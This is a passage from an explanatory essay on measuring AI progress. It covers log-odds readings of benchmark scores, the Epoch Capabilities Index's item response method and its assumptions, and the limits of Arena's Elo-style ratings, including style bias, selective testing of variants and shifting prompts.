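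| Model | Estimated capability | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 1.01 | |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.61 | 0.99 |

The ratio of the two steps is about 1.6, so "twice" is an overestimate. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the early models are especially unreliable, because they had only a few models from 2019 to 2023. Comparing the two steps also assumes that the scale measures distances properly, an assumption open to the objections in the first section.

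A likely reason for the disappointment is that OpenAI had released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the same data, o3 scored 2.48, so GPT-5 was only 0.13 units better than a model that people had been using for less than four months. That is about three months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. Users who moved to GPT-5 directly from GPT-4 saw a much larger change than those who moved from o3.

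The trend didn't level off afterwards either. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' method to newer results. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the index's rise was continuing "unabated".

### FrontierMath's rise

FrontierMath went from almost unsolved to nearly solved in less than two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts he made for an expert panel in August 2025. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

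Todd attributes the mistake to being unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and to underrating gains at scores near zero. On a logarithmic curve, he notes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. These gains are also similar in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% is two percentage points, like the rise from 2% to 4%, but its log-odds gain is only 0.20.

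The next table converts the best scores on FrontierMath to log-odds. The figures up to the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the last comes from Todd. The final column assumes that a third of the original problems had fatal errors and that no model matched their faulty answers.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Log-odds allowing for faulty problems |
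|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Late 2024, after o3 | 24% | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| End of 2025 | 41% | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| September 2026 (corrected test) | 94% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

From the end of 2025 to September 2026, the best score rose by 3.1 log-odds units, or 2.3 after correcting for faulty problems. On these assumptions, about a quarter of the apparent gain came from repairing the test.

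Whether progress on FrontierMath sped up in 2026 depends on whether the earlier gain is measured from o3's result or from just before it. Measured from o3's result, the corrected gain was only about 1 unit during 2025, so 2026 looks far faster. Measured from just before o3, the gain was 3.9 units by the end of 2025, and the monthly pace is roughly the same in both periods. One benchmark with a few record scores isn't enough to establish whether progress sped up, but neither measurement shows a plateau.

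FrontierMath can no longer show whether AI progress in mathematics has stalled. By 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in Tier 4, its hardest part, at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Solving every problem at least once is easier than solving them all in one run, because it counts successes across many attempts. Even so, any future curve for Tier 4 will be nearly flat, whether or not AI models get better at mathematics.

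### What a real plateau would look like

A flat curve is strong evidence that ability has stopped rising if scores are near 50%, but almost no evidence if they are near 99%, because the same improvement raises scores much less near the maximum. For example, if frontier models improve by 1 log-odds unit on a test of 300 sound questions, a score of 50% rises to 73%, a gain of about six times its standard error. A score of 95% rises by 3 points, or about two standard errors, and a score of 99% rises by only 0.6 points, which is less than one standard error.

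The test must also still separate models of different strength. It does if a developer's small model scores well below its large one and older models score below both. If several generations of frontier models get the same score on such a test, they are most likely equally good at whatever it measures. If small and large models all get the same score, the test may be the problem.

A flat curve on one benchmark shows a plateau in only one skill. Evidence of a general stall would require flat results in several unrelated fields, over a period long enough for the earlier trend to have produced a clear gain. It would also help to compare models at a fixed running cost, because a graph of scores alone doesn't show when models become cheaper to run. In First Proof's tests, the bill for OpenAI's entry fell from $117 to $36 between two rounds.

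The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025 fail this check. During 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, according to Epoch AI. Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 24% to 41% even with its faulty problems. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, progress beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. These tests cover different fields, and OSWorld and FrontierMath both had plenty of room for improvement at the start of the year. By late 2026, a similar check needed newer tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which still separated the leading models.

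## How do item response models put different benchmarks on one scale?

Average scores are not comparable when AI models have taken different tests. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. To deal with it, psychologists developed item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together.

The best-known index of this kind for AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses this equation from Ho and colleagues:

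expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from the four-model example. Statisticians call it a link function because it is the curve assumed to link the gap between capability and difficulty to an expected score.

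Most IRT models use right or wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead treat each benchmark as one question scored between 0 and 1, because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results.

A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of capability it can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

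| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML works over a range of ability almost three times as wide.

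### How shared tests link models

Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 73% on a hard one, and the two models have no benchmark in common. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. For simplicity, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

The third model's score of 88% on the easy benchmark has log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. Its score of 27% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of −1, so its capability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. The old model's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the new model's capability is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

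Estimating the slopes as well requires at least two models with scores on both benchmarks. If one model beats the other by 2 log-odds units on the easy benchmark and by 1 on the hard benchmark, the easy benchmark's slope must be twice as steep.

GPT-5 mini is an example of a linking model. At its medium setting, it scored 78% on a mock high-school competition exam and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. These scores connect older models that could only do the exam with newer ones that have nearly mastered the exam.

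Real scores never fit together perfectly, because every model does better on some tests than its overall capability would suggest. Ho and colleagues therefore searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They did not use release dates or information about computing power, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

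The designer of an average chooses how much each benchmark counts, but in an item response model the weights depend on the benchmarks' slopes and on how close each score is to 50%. If luck adds 10 percentage points to a score near 50%, the implied capability rises by about 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 2 on ARC-AGI. Since statistical weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, an ARC-AGI score counts about seven times as much as an equally noisy WeirdML score.

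### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all the slopes by 10 also changes no predictions, because α(C − D) stays the same. Test results therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, and whoever fits the model has to choose both.

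Ho and colleagues gave the language test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead fixes two models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale these models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. A gap of 0.84 units became 20 points, so one old unit is worth about 23.8 points:

ECI ≈ 86.9 + 23.8C

The table applies this formula to four other models and compares the results with the scores that Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026.

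| Model | Original capability | Converted to ECI | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The two sets of scores differ by at most 1.5 points, although Epoch AI had added many models and benchmarks in between.

The average pace of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 ECI points a year. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the number but not the ratio between two paces. Epoch AI therefore says that only relative changes in the ECI's slope indicate faster or slower progress.

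### The data behind the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU, it relies on developers' own reports, which may be selective.

Before fitting the item response model, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing and for known faulty questions. For example, it puts the share of faulty questions in Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath at 43%, so a recorded score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. If an AI model has several effort settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark.

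Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023, because they have too few results, and any model with fewer than four scores. It now also requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90% after the corrections. When Ho and colleagues lowered their own minimum, most estimates hardly changed, but more models appeared implausibly strong or weak.

There is still little data for fitting these models. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, about five scores per parameter. Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of people.

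Slopes are especially hard to estimate from sparse data. If every weak model scores about 0% on a benchmark and every strong model scores about 100%, a steeper curve always fits slightly better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. Ho and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that increases with the square of the fitted values, so very steep slopes incur a large penalty. Lewis doubts that this is the right trade-off, because the penalty biases the numbers that people want to know, but thinks its effect is probably small.

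New benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale. If the best model scores 2%, the benchmark could be somewhat too hard for current models or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. As better models take them, the difficulty estimates change, which can shift the ECI of older models even if nobody retests them.

Because the ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single item, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The ECI already includes FrontierMath as two benchmarks, Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The current ECI also includes METR's time horizons, so it and the time-horizon trend are not fully independent evidence about the pace of progress.

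### The Bayesian revision

The original fit produced a single best value for each capability. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the model many times on resampled data to see how much the values vary. Its analysis of the September 2026 data still used 500 such samples.

In 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how plausible each value is before using the data, and updates it with the observed scores. This gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is now the mean of its range, and Epoch AI reports a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

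The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so they have little influence. The prior for slopes replaces the old penalty and pulls poorly measured slopes towards a typical slope. The penalty pulled them towards zero, which Lewis had criticised as making little theoretical sense.

The new model also treats chance errors differently. If a benchmark's expected score is p and its noise at the midpoint is s, the standard deviation of the score is

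2s√(p(1 − p))

If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 4.4 points at 95%. The original method, least squares, in effect assumes the same noise at every expected score and on every benchmark. The new version estimates s separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

The new formula gives more weight to scores near the ceiling. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 95% would determine a model's capability to within about 10 ECI points under constant noise of 10 percentage points, but to within about 4.4 under the new formula. The score therefore gets about five times as much weight. This is an improvement if Epoch AI knows the true ceiling. If undiscovered faulty questions are lowering scores, the error in the ceiling now distorts the estimates for the strongest models more.

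Epoch AI's description of the new method doesn't list how much each model's score changed. The September bootstrap results show the problems that any replacement must address. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which extends much further above the score than below it. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, had an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If scores rise 13 points a year, 3 points in either direction is about three months of progress.

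In both versions, the two anchor models have no uncertainty because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors. In the September results, GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5 in capability, had an interval 2 points wide, compared with 6 points for Claude Fable 5 and 9 points for GPT-4. The trend is therefore less certain at its ends than in the middle, so a change of pace is harder to establish at the ends.

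Other groups have adapted the same approach. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four.

### Would a different curve give a different trend?

The logistic curve is a modeling assumption. Ho and colleagues chose it because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, and they expected a smooth transition between those limits. They also tried a clipped linear link, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side.

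The logistic curve and the clipped line fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, and both typically missed the actual score by about 10 percentage points. A different criterion, AIC, slightly favoured the logistic curve. The data therefore don't show which one is right.

On a single benchmark, the choice of link function can decide whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 70%, then to 90%, then to 98%, over equal periods. With a clipped linear link, the gains in capability are proportional to 20, 20 and 8, so progress slows at the end. With a logistic link, the gains are 0.85, 1.35 and 1.69 log-odds units, so progress speeds up throughout.

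Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem. When scores on one test approach the ceiling, scores on another are usually in the middle of their range, where the two curves are similar. Lewis expects that changing the link function would alter details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models, but leave the overall picture much the same.

To illustrate this, Lewis removed the distances between scores by replacing each model's ECI with its rank. The ranks correlated with the original scores at about 0.97, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of the ECI.

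But a correlation of 0.97 is weak support for any claim about acceleration. If one measure rises in proportion to time and another rises with the square of time, their correlation over a period that starts at zero is also about 0.97. Yet the squared measure gains seven times as much in the last quarter of the period as in the first, while the other grows at a constant rate.

Data can sometimes show which link is right. Lewis gives the example of chess ratings, which switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. The two curves differed mainly for very unlikely results. On AI benchmarks, the equivalent scores, near 0% and 100%, are noisy and distorted by faulty questions, so they are much less informative about the link.

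### Why every benchmark needs the same shape

Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve. Epoch AI lets each benchmark's curve shift sideways and stretch, but not change its basic shape. Within any one benchmark, whether of chess puzzles or coding tasks, a rise from 27% to 50% therefore has to represent as large a gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%.

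Scores on the newest benchmarks could keep rising as fast as ever while AI progress slows down, if each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range of ability. Progress could also speed up without scores rising any faster, if new benchmarks cover wider and wider ranges. An item response model can distinguish these cases from steady progress, but only because it assumes that the curves relating ability to score have the same shape for every benchmark.

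To see why, take any smooth, rising function g and define a new capability scale B = g(C). A benchmark's expected score in terms of B is

σ(α(g⁻¹(B) − D))

where g⁻¹ converts B back into C. Every model has exactly the same predicted scores as before, so B fits the data as well as C does. But g can bend, so capability can rise steadily on one scale and accelerate on the other. The only reason to prefer C is that all the benchmarks' curves are logistic on that scale, while on B each has a different, distorted shape.

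A strong bend would be easy to notice because the curve would no longer look logistic. In the four-model example, let B be e^C, which resembles a time horizon in minutes. On the hard benchmark, going from 10% to 50% then takes 18 units of B, and going from 50% to 90% takes 161. On a logistic curve, the two distances would be equal.

A milder bend is much harder to rule out. The ECI frontier rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Suppose the size of a "true" unit changes gradually, so that progress that looks steady in ECI points actually doubles in pace over that range. On the true scale, ARC-AGI's curve would then be about 14% wider between 50% and 80% than between 20% and 50%. A logistic curve with the same midpoint would miss the scores at 20% and 80% by only about 1.5 percentage points, while the typical error in Ho and colleagues' fit is about 10 percentage points.

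The same bend would be easier to see on wider benchmarks such as WeirdML, where it would produce misses of 3 to 4 points. With over a thousand scores, analysts could perhaps detect such a pattern across many benchmarks, but they would first need to know the ceilings, because a slightly wrong ceiling would also make the curves lopsided.

Benchmarks probably don't all share a shape, because a benchmark's curve is the sum of its questions' curves and so depends on how their difficulties are spread. If half of the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3, all with slope 1, a model's score rises by 20 points as its ability rises from −3 to −1. The score rises by only 10 points from −1 to 1, because the model has already solved most of the easy questions and can still solve few of the hard ones, and by 20 again from 1 to 3. If ability rose steadily, a single logistic curve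 fitted to this benchmark would wrongly show a slowdown in the middle.

One response is to drop the shared shape and assume only that better models tend to score higher. This approach, which Lewis compares to Mokken scaling, works with almost any data but recovers only the order of the models. The opposite response is to keep only benchmarks with the same slope, as in the four-model example. This gives an interval scale, but only for success at benchmark questions. The ECI lies between the two. One ECI point adds 0.08 log-odds on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, so a point doesn't have a fixed meaning even in terms of success on tests.

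Using Epoch AI's code, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty. The parameter α is there to account for differences in slope, so this doesn't prove that the index is wrong. Lewis also notes that most test results come from recent models, which score near the ceiling on older benchmarks and so leave little data for estimating their slopes. But the change makes the apparent pace of progress depend on getting the slopes right, particularly in 2024, when the ECI's trend also became steeper.

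### Equal steps and growing children

Epoch AI intends the ECI to be a linear (interval) scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index came out, METR's time horizon doubled with roughly every 5 points.

It isn't clear how to check whether two jumps are equally impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with jumps between familiar models, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5, but concede that people's intuitions about models are vague. Lewis thinks the distances between models come from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions or any deeper notion of capability.

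School testing has a closely related problem. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same maths test, so researchers who want to track children's progress use vertical scaling, which links a series of increasingly difficult tests through shared questions. Lewis describes this as notoriously difficult: depending on the method, children seem either to improve faster and faster as they go through school or to level off, and there is little evidence about which is true.

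Suppose, for example, that third-graders get 50% of a set of shared questions right and fourth-graders get 70%. On a second set, fourth-graders get 80% and fifth-graders get 92%. Growth from one grade to the next slows from 20 to 12 when measured in percentage points, but speeds up from 0.85 to 1.06 when the same answers are measured in log-odds.

AI researchers can test models more extensively than schools can test students, because models don't get tired and researchers can reset them between tests. In principle, researchers could run every available model on every benchmark. The extra overlap would make the estimated difficulties and slopes more precise, but researchers would still have to choose the shape of the curve.

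## What do Elo-style ratings say about progress over time?

Elo-style ratings compare AI models with each other, while item response models compare them by how well they answer test questions. Two models answer the same request, a judge picks the better answer, and a statistical method turns many such results into one rating per model. The scale has no maximum because a new model can always beat the current best. These ratings therefore seem well suited to tracking progress after benchmarks saturate. The ECI leaves them out because Epoch AI's method needs scores between 0 and 1.

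### From wins to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a positive strength π. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two times out of three. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is logarithmic: multiplying the strength by 10 adds 400 points to the rating S. The formula then becomes

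P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

| Rating gap | Chance that the stronger model wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 |
| 347 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 | 4.61 |

One log-odds unit is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. In log-odds units, the Elo formula is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two models' abilities. This is the same curve as in the four-model example, except that an opponent's ability replaces a benchmark's difficulty. Psychologists call it the one-parameter item response model, because each question has its own difficulty but not its own slope.

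The two models also agree when both competitors answer the same question. Suppose that A and B answer a question of difficulty d, and that a model wins if it alone is right. If p_A and p_B are their chances of being right, the odds that A wins are

p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)) = e^(a − d) / e^(b − d) = e^(a − b)

Question difficulty cancels out, so easy and hard questions give the same rating gap. The four invented models gain 2 log-odds units a year, so each would beat its predecessor 88% of the time and the ratings would climb by a steady 347 points a year. This result depends on ignoring questions that both models get right or both get wrong.

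### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ratings of AI models come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The website reveals the models' names after the vote.

Arena at first used the Elo system's updating rule. As *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) describes it, a rating changes after each match by K × (actual result − expected result), where K is a constant. In December 2023 Arena switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The fit uses logistic regression to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

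Researchers at Michigan found that Bradley-Terry ratings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a system from e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Voters also like long and heavily formatted answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression. Length had about eight times the effect of lists, the next strongest feature. With these controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

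If newer models write longer answers, any rating gain from the extra length looks like progress unless the ratings control for style. But controlling for style may hide real progress because, as LMSYS acknowledges, some of the extra length is useful, such as when an answer explains its reasoning. Arena's default text ranking now controls for style, so a graph that joins it to uncontrolled scores from 2024 would mix two measures.

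### When voters can't tell two answers apart

Counting ties as half a win can change the shape of the trend in ratings. Suppose that voters judge only whether answers are correct, call a tie when both models are right or both are wrong, and compare each of the four invented models only with its predecessor. The table shows the rating gaps when every prompt has difficulty −1 (easy) and when every prompt has difficulty 3 (hard).

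| Comparison | Ties ignored | Ties count as half, easy prompts | Ties count as half, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model against first | 347 | 174 | 14 |
| Third against second | 347 | 78 | 78 |
| Fourth against third | 347 | 14 | 174 |

Ability rises steadily, but the ratings seem to level off on easy prompts and accelerate on hard ones. In the last comparison on easy prompts, about 95% of votes are ties. The rating gaps are the same on average if voters guess instead of calling a tie. Arena's ratings have no ceiling in theory, but they can saturate if visitors keep asking questions that every good model can answer.

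People disagree about how well Arena's voters judge. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that voters agreed well with experts. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the question, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If a constant share of votes were random, every rating gap between models would shrink. Poor judgment would flatten the trend over time only if voters got worse at telling the newest models apart.

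The best evidence on whether voters change comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared the same voters over time, and when they controlled for language, topic and difficulty.

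Voters' preferences between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, and the share of ties stayed flat throughout. Voters had become harder to please but no worse at picking the stronger model. However, the study ends in August 2024, and its method can't test whether newer models are harder to tell apart.

Arena's votes can therefore support opposite conclusions about progress. The average rating of the models in its battles rose from 823 to 1,067 over the period, which looks like rapid improvement. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, which looks like a plateau. The ratings are the better guide to progress because they compare answers with each other rather than with a rising standard.

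Even so, pickier voters can affect ratings. Suppose that a rating system counts "both are bad" as a tie, and that the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the size of the drop that Chen and colleagues found in 2024, the rating gap shrinks from about 82 points to about 65, even though neither model has changed.

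### Links between old and new models

Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so their overall level is set by convention, as it is on the ECI. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, to 1,114. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar score, 1,124, in an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* with data from 2025, but only because *Arena-Rank* uses a different scale.

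LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Gemini 4 Carbon as the top text model in late October 2026, with a score of 1,528. If Mixtral is still at 1,114, the formula predicts that, after controlling for style, Gemini would win 92% of votes between them. Few voters are likely to have compared the two directly, so the prediction relies on a chain of comparisons through models released in between.

A chain of comparisons can mislead if the prompts change along the way. Suppose model B beats model A by 100 points on 2024 prompts, and model C beats B by 200 points on harder 2026 prompts. The second step looks like twice as much progress as the first. But if harder prompts separate models more sharply, B might also beat A by 200 points on the 2026 prompts, which would make the two steps equal. Checking this requires comparing A and B on the 2026 prompts, which isn't possible if Arena has retired A.

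Arena's prompts have changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into battles. These sessions have longer and harder prompts and more coding, and every vote picks a winner because Arena discards the battles that users skip. Harder prompts and fewer ties would both tend to widen the gaps between models' ratings. Arena also added terms to its regression to correct for two biases in these votes, one of them towards the answer on the left.

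Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated how this can affect rankings, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the prompts shifted towards the second kind, the final ranking depended on whether D was still competing.

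Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't supply votes on today's prompts for a model that Arena has retired. And if no model in one group has ever faced a model in another, the votes can't determine the gap between the groups.

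Preferences can also be circular, which no single rating can represent. Suppose that voters prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each by 60 to 40. This can happen when each model is best at a different kind of task. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating. But if Arena retires A before C arrives, each new model is rated about 70 points above the last. The trend then shows a gain of 141 points from A to C, even though voters prefer A to C.

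### Models selected and trained for Arena

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names and publish only the one they choose. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on Arena. In their test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

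The researchers also simulated the gain from picking the best variant, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

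Arena is right that new votes remove an advantage gained by luck. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points in either direction, so the best of 27 identical variants would start a little over 20 points too high and lose that advantage as votes came in. But new votes won't remove the advantage of a variant that really does suit Arena's voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called Meta's high-scoring version of Llama 4 Maverick "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit, but Willison, a software developer and blogger, objects that selective publication encourages them to game the ranking.

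Arena still allows private testing of several variants, but it now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If the amount of selection stays constant, it raises the whole trend without making it steeper, as with selective reporting of benchmarks. Singh and colleagues' three months of data don't show whether the practice was growing.

Training on Arena's data may have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the data came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, which is a gain of about 200 Elo points. The score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes,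 so the gain on Arena itself could be smaller. The experiment still shows that a model can win far more comparisons without scoring higher on a test of knowledge.

### Fragile ranks and sturdier trends

The order of the top models can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing first place required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

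This is a worst case, since removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. Two votes among thousands hardly move a rating, so the result mainly shows that the two models were nearly tied. This near-tie matters for claims about which model leads, and Arena now reports a range of possible ranks for each model. The long-term trend, a rise of hundreds of points over several years, is much less sensitive to individual votes, but changes in prompts or voters can still distort it.

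### Arena beside the ECI

Little published work seems to compare the slope of top Arena ratings with that of another index. *What is LMArena actually measuring* compares Arena scores with a linear forecast and discusses possible reasons the scores rose more than predicted. One possibility is that models were becoming more persuasive. Another is that the forecast was wrong from the start because the forecasters had data on too few frontier models.

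The two scales can differ on how far apart models are. In LMArena's example ratings, which don't control for style, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 1,079 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o scores 1,078. The customised Llama 4 Maverick scores 1,067, so the formula predicts that it would win 48% of votes against o3. On the ECI, o3 is nearly 10 points ahead even of GPT-4.5, which is much larger than GPT-4o but also isn't a reasoning model. That gap is roughly nine months of progress at the ECI's average pace.

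This is probably partly because many Arena prompts don't need long reasoning. When Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, and those prompts separated the models more sharply. A trend in the overall ratings may therefore show less of the gain from reasoning models than the ECI does.

### Why winning more can mean improving only a little

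Even with perfect judges and unchanging prompts, win rates would be an imperfect measure of ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that the best chess engines never lose to humans, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The engines sometimes find superhuman moves, but they win mainly because a player has to make a clear mistake to lose a high-level game, and engines don't make such mistakes.

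A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that two players make equally good moves except for occasional blunders, and that whoever blunders first loses. If A blunders on a small share e_A of moves and B on a share e_B, then A's chance of winning is about

e_B / (e_A + e_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength equal to 1/e, so halving the blunder rate always adds about 120 rating points. Going from one blunder in 5,000 moves to one in 10,000 adds as many points as going from one in 50 to one in 100, even though it improves only one move in every 10,000 rather than one in every 100. A player could gain hundreds of points by blundering less often, without ever finding a better plan.

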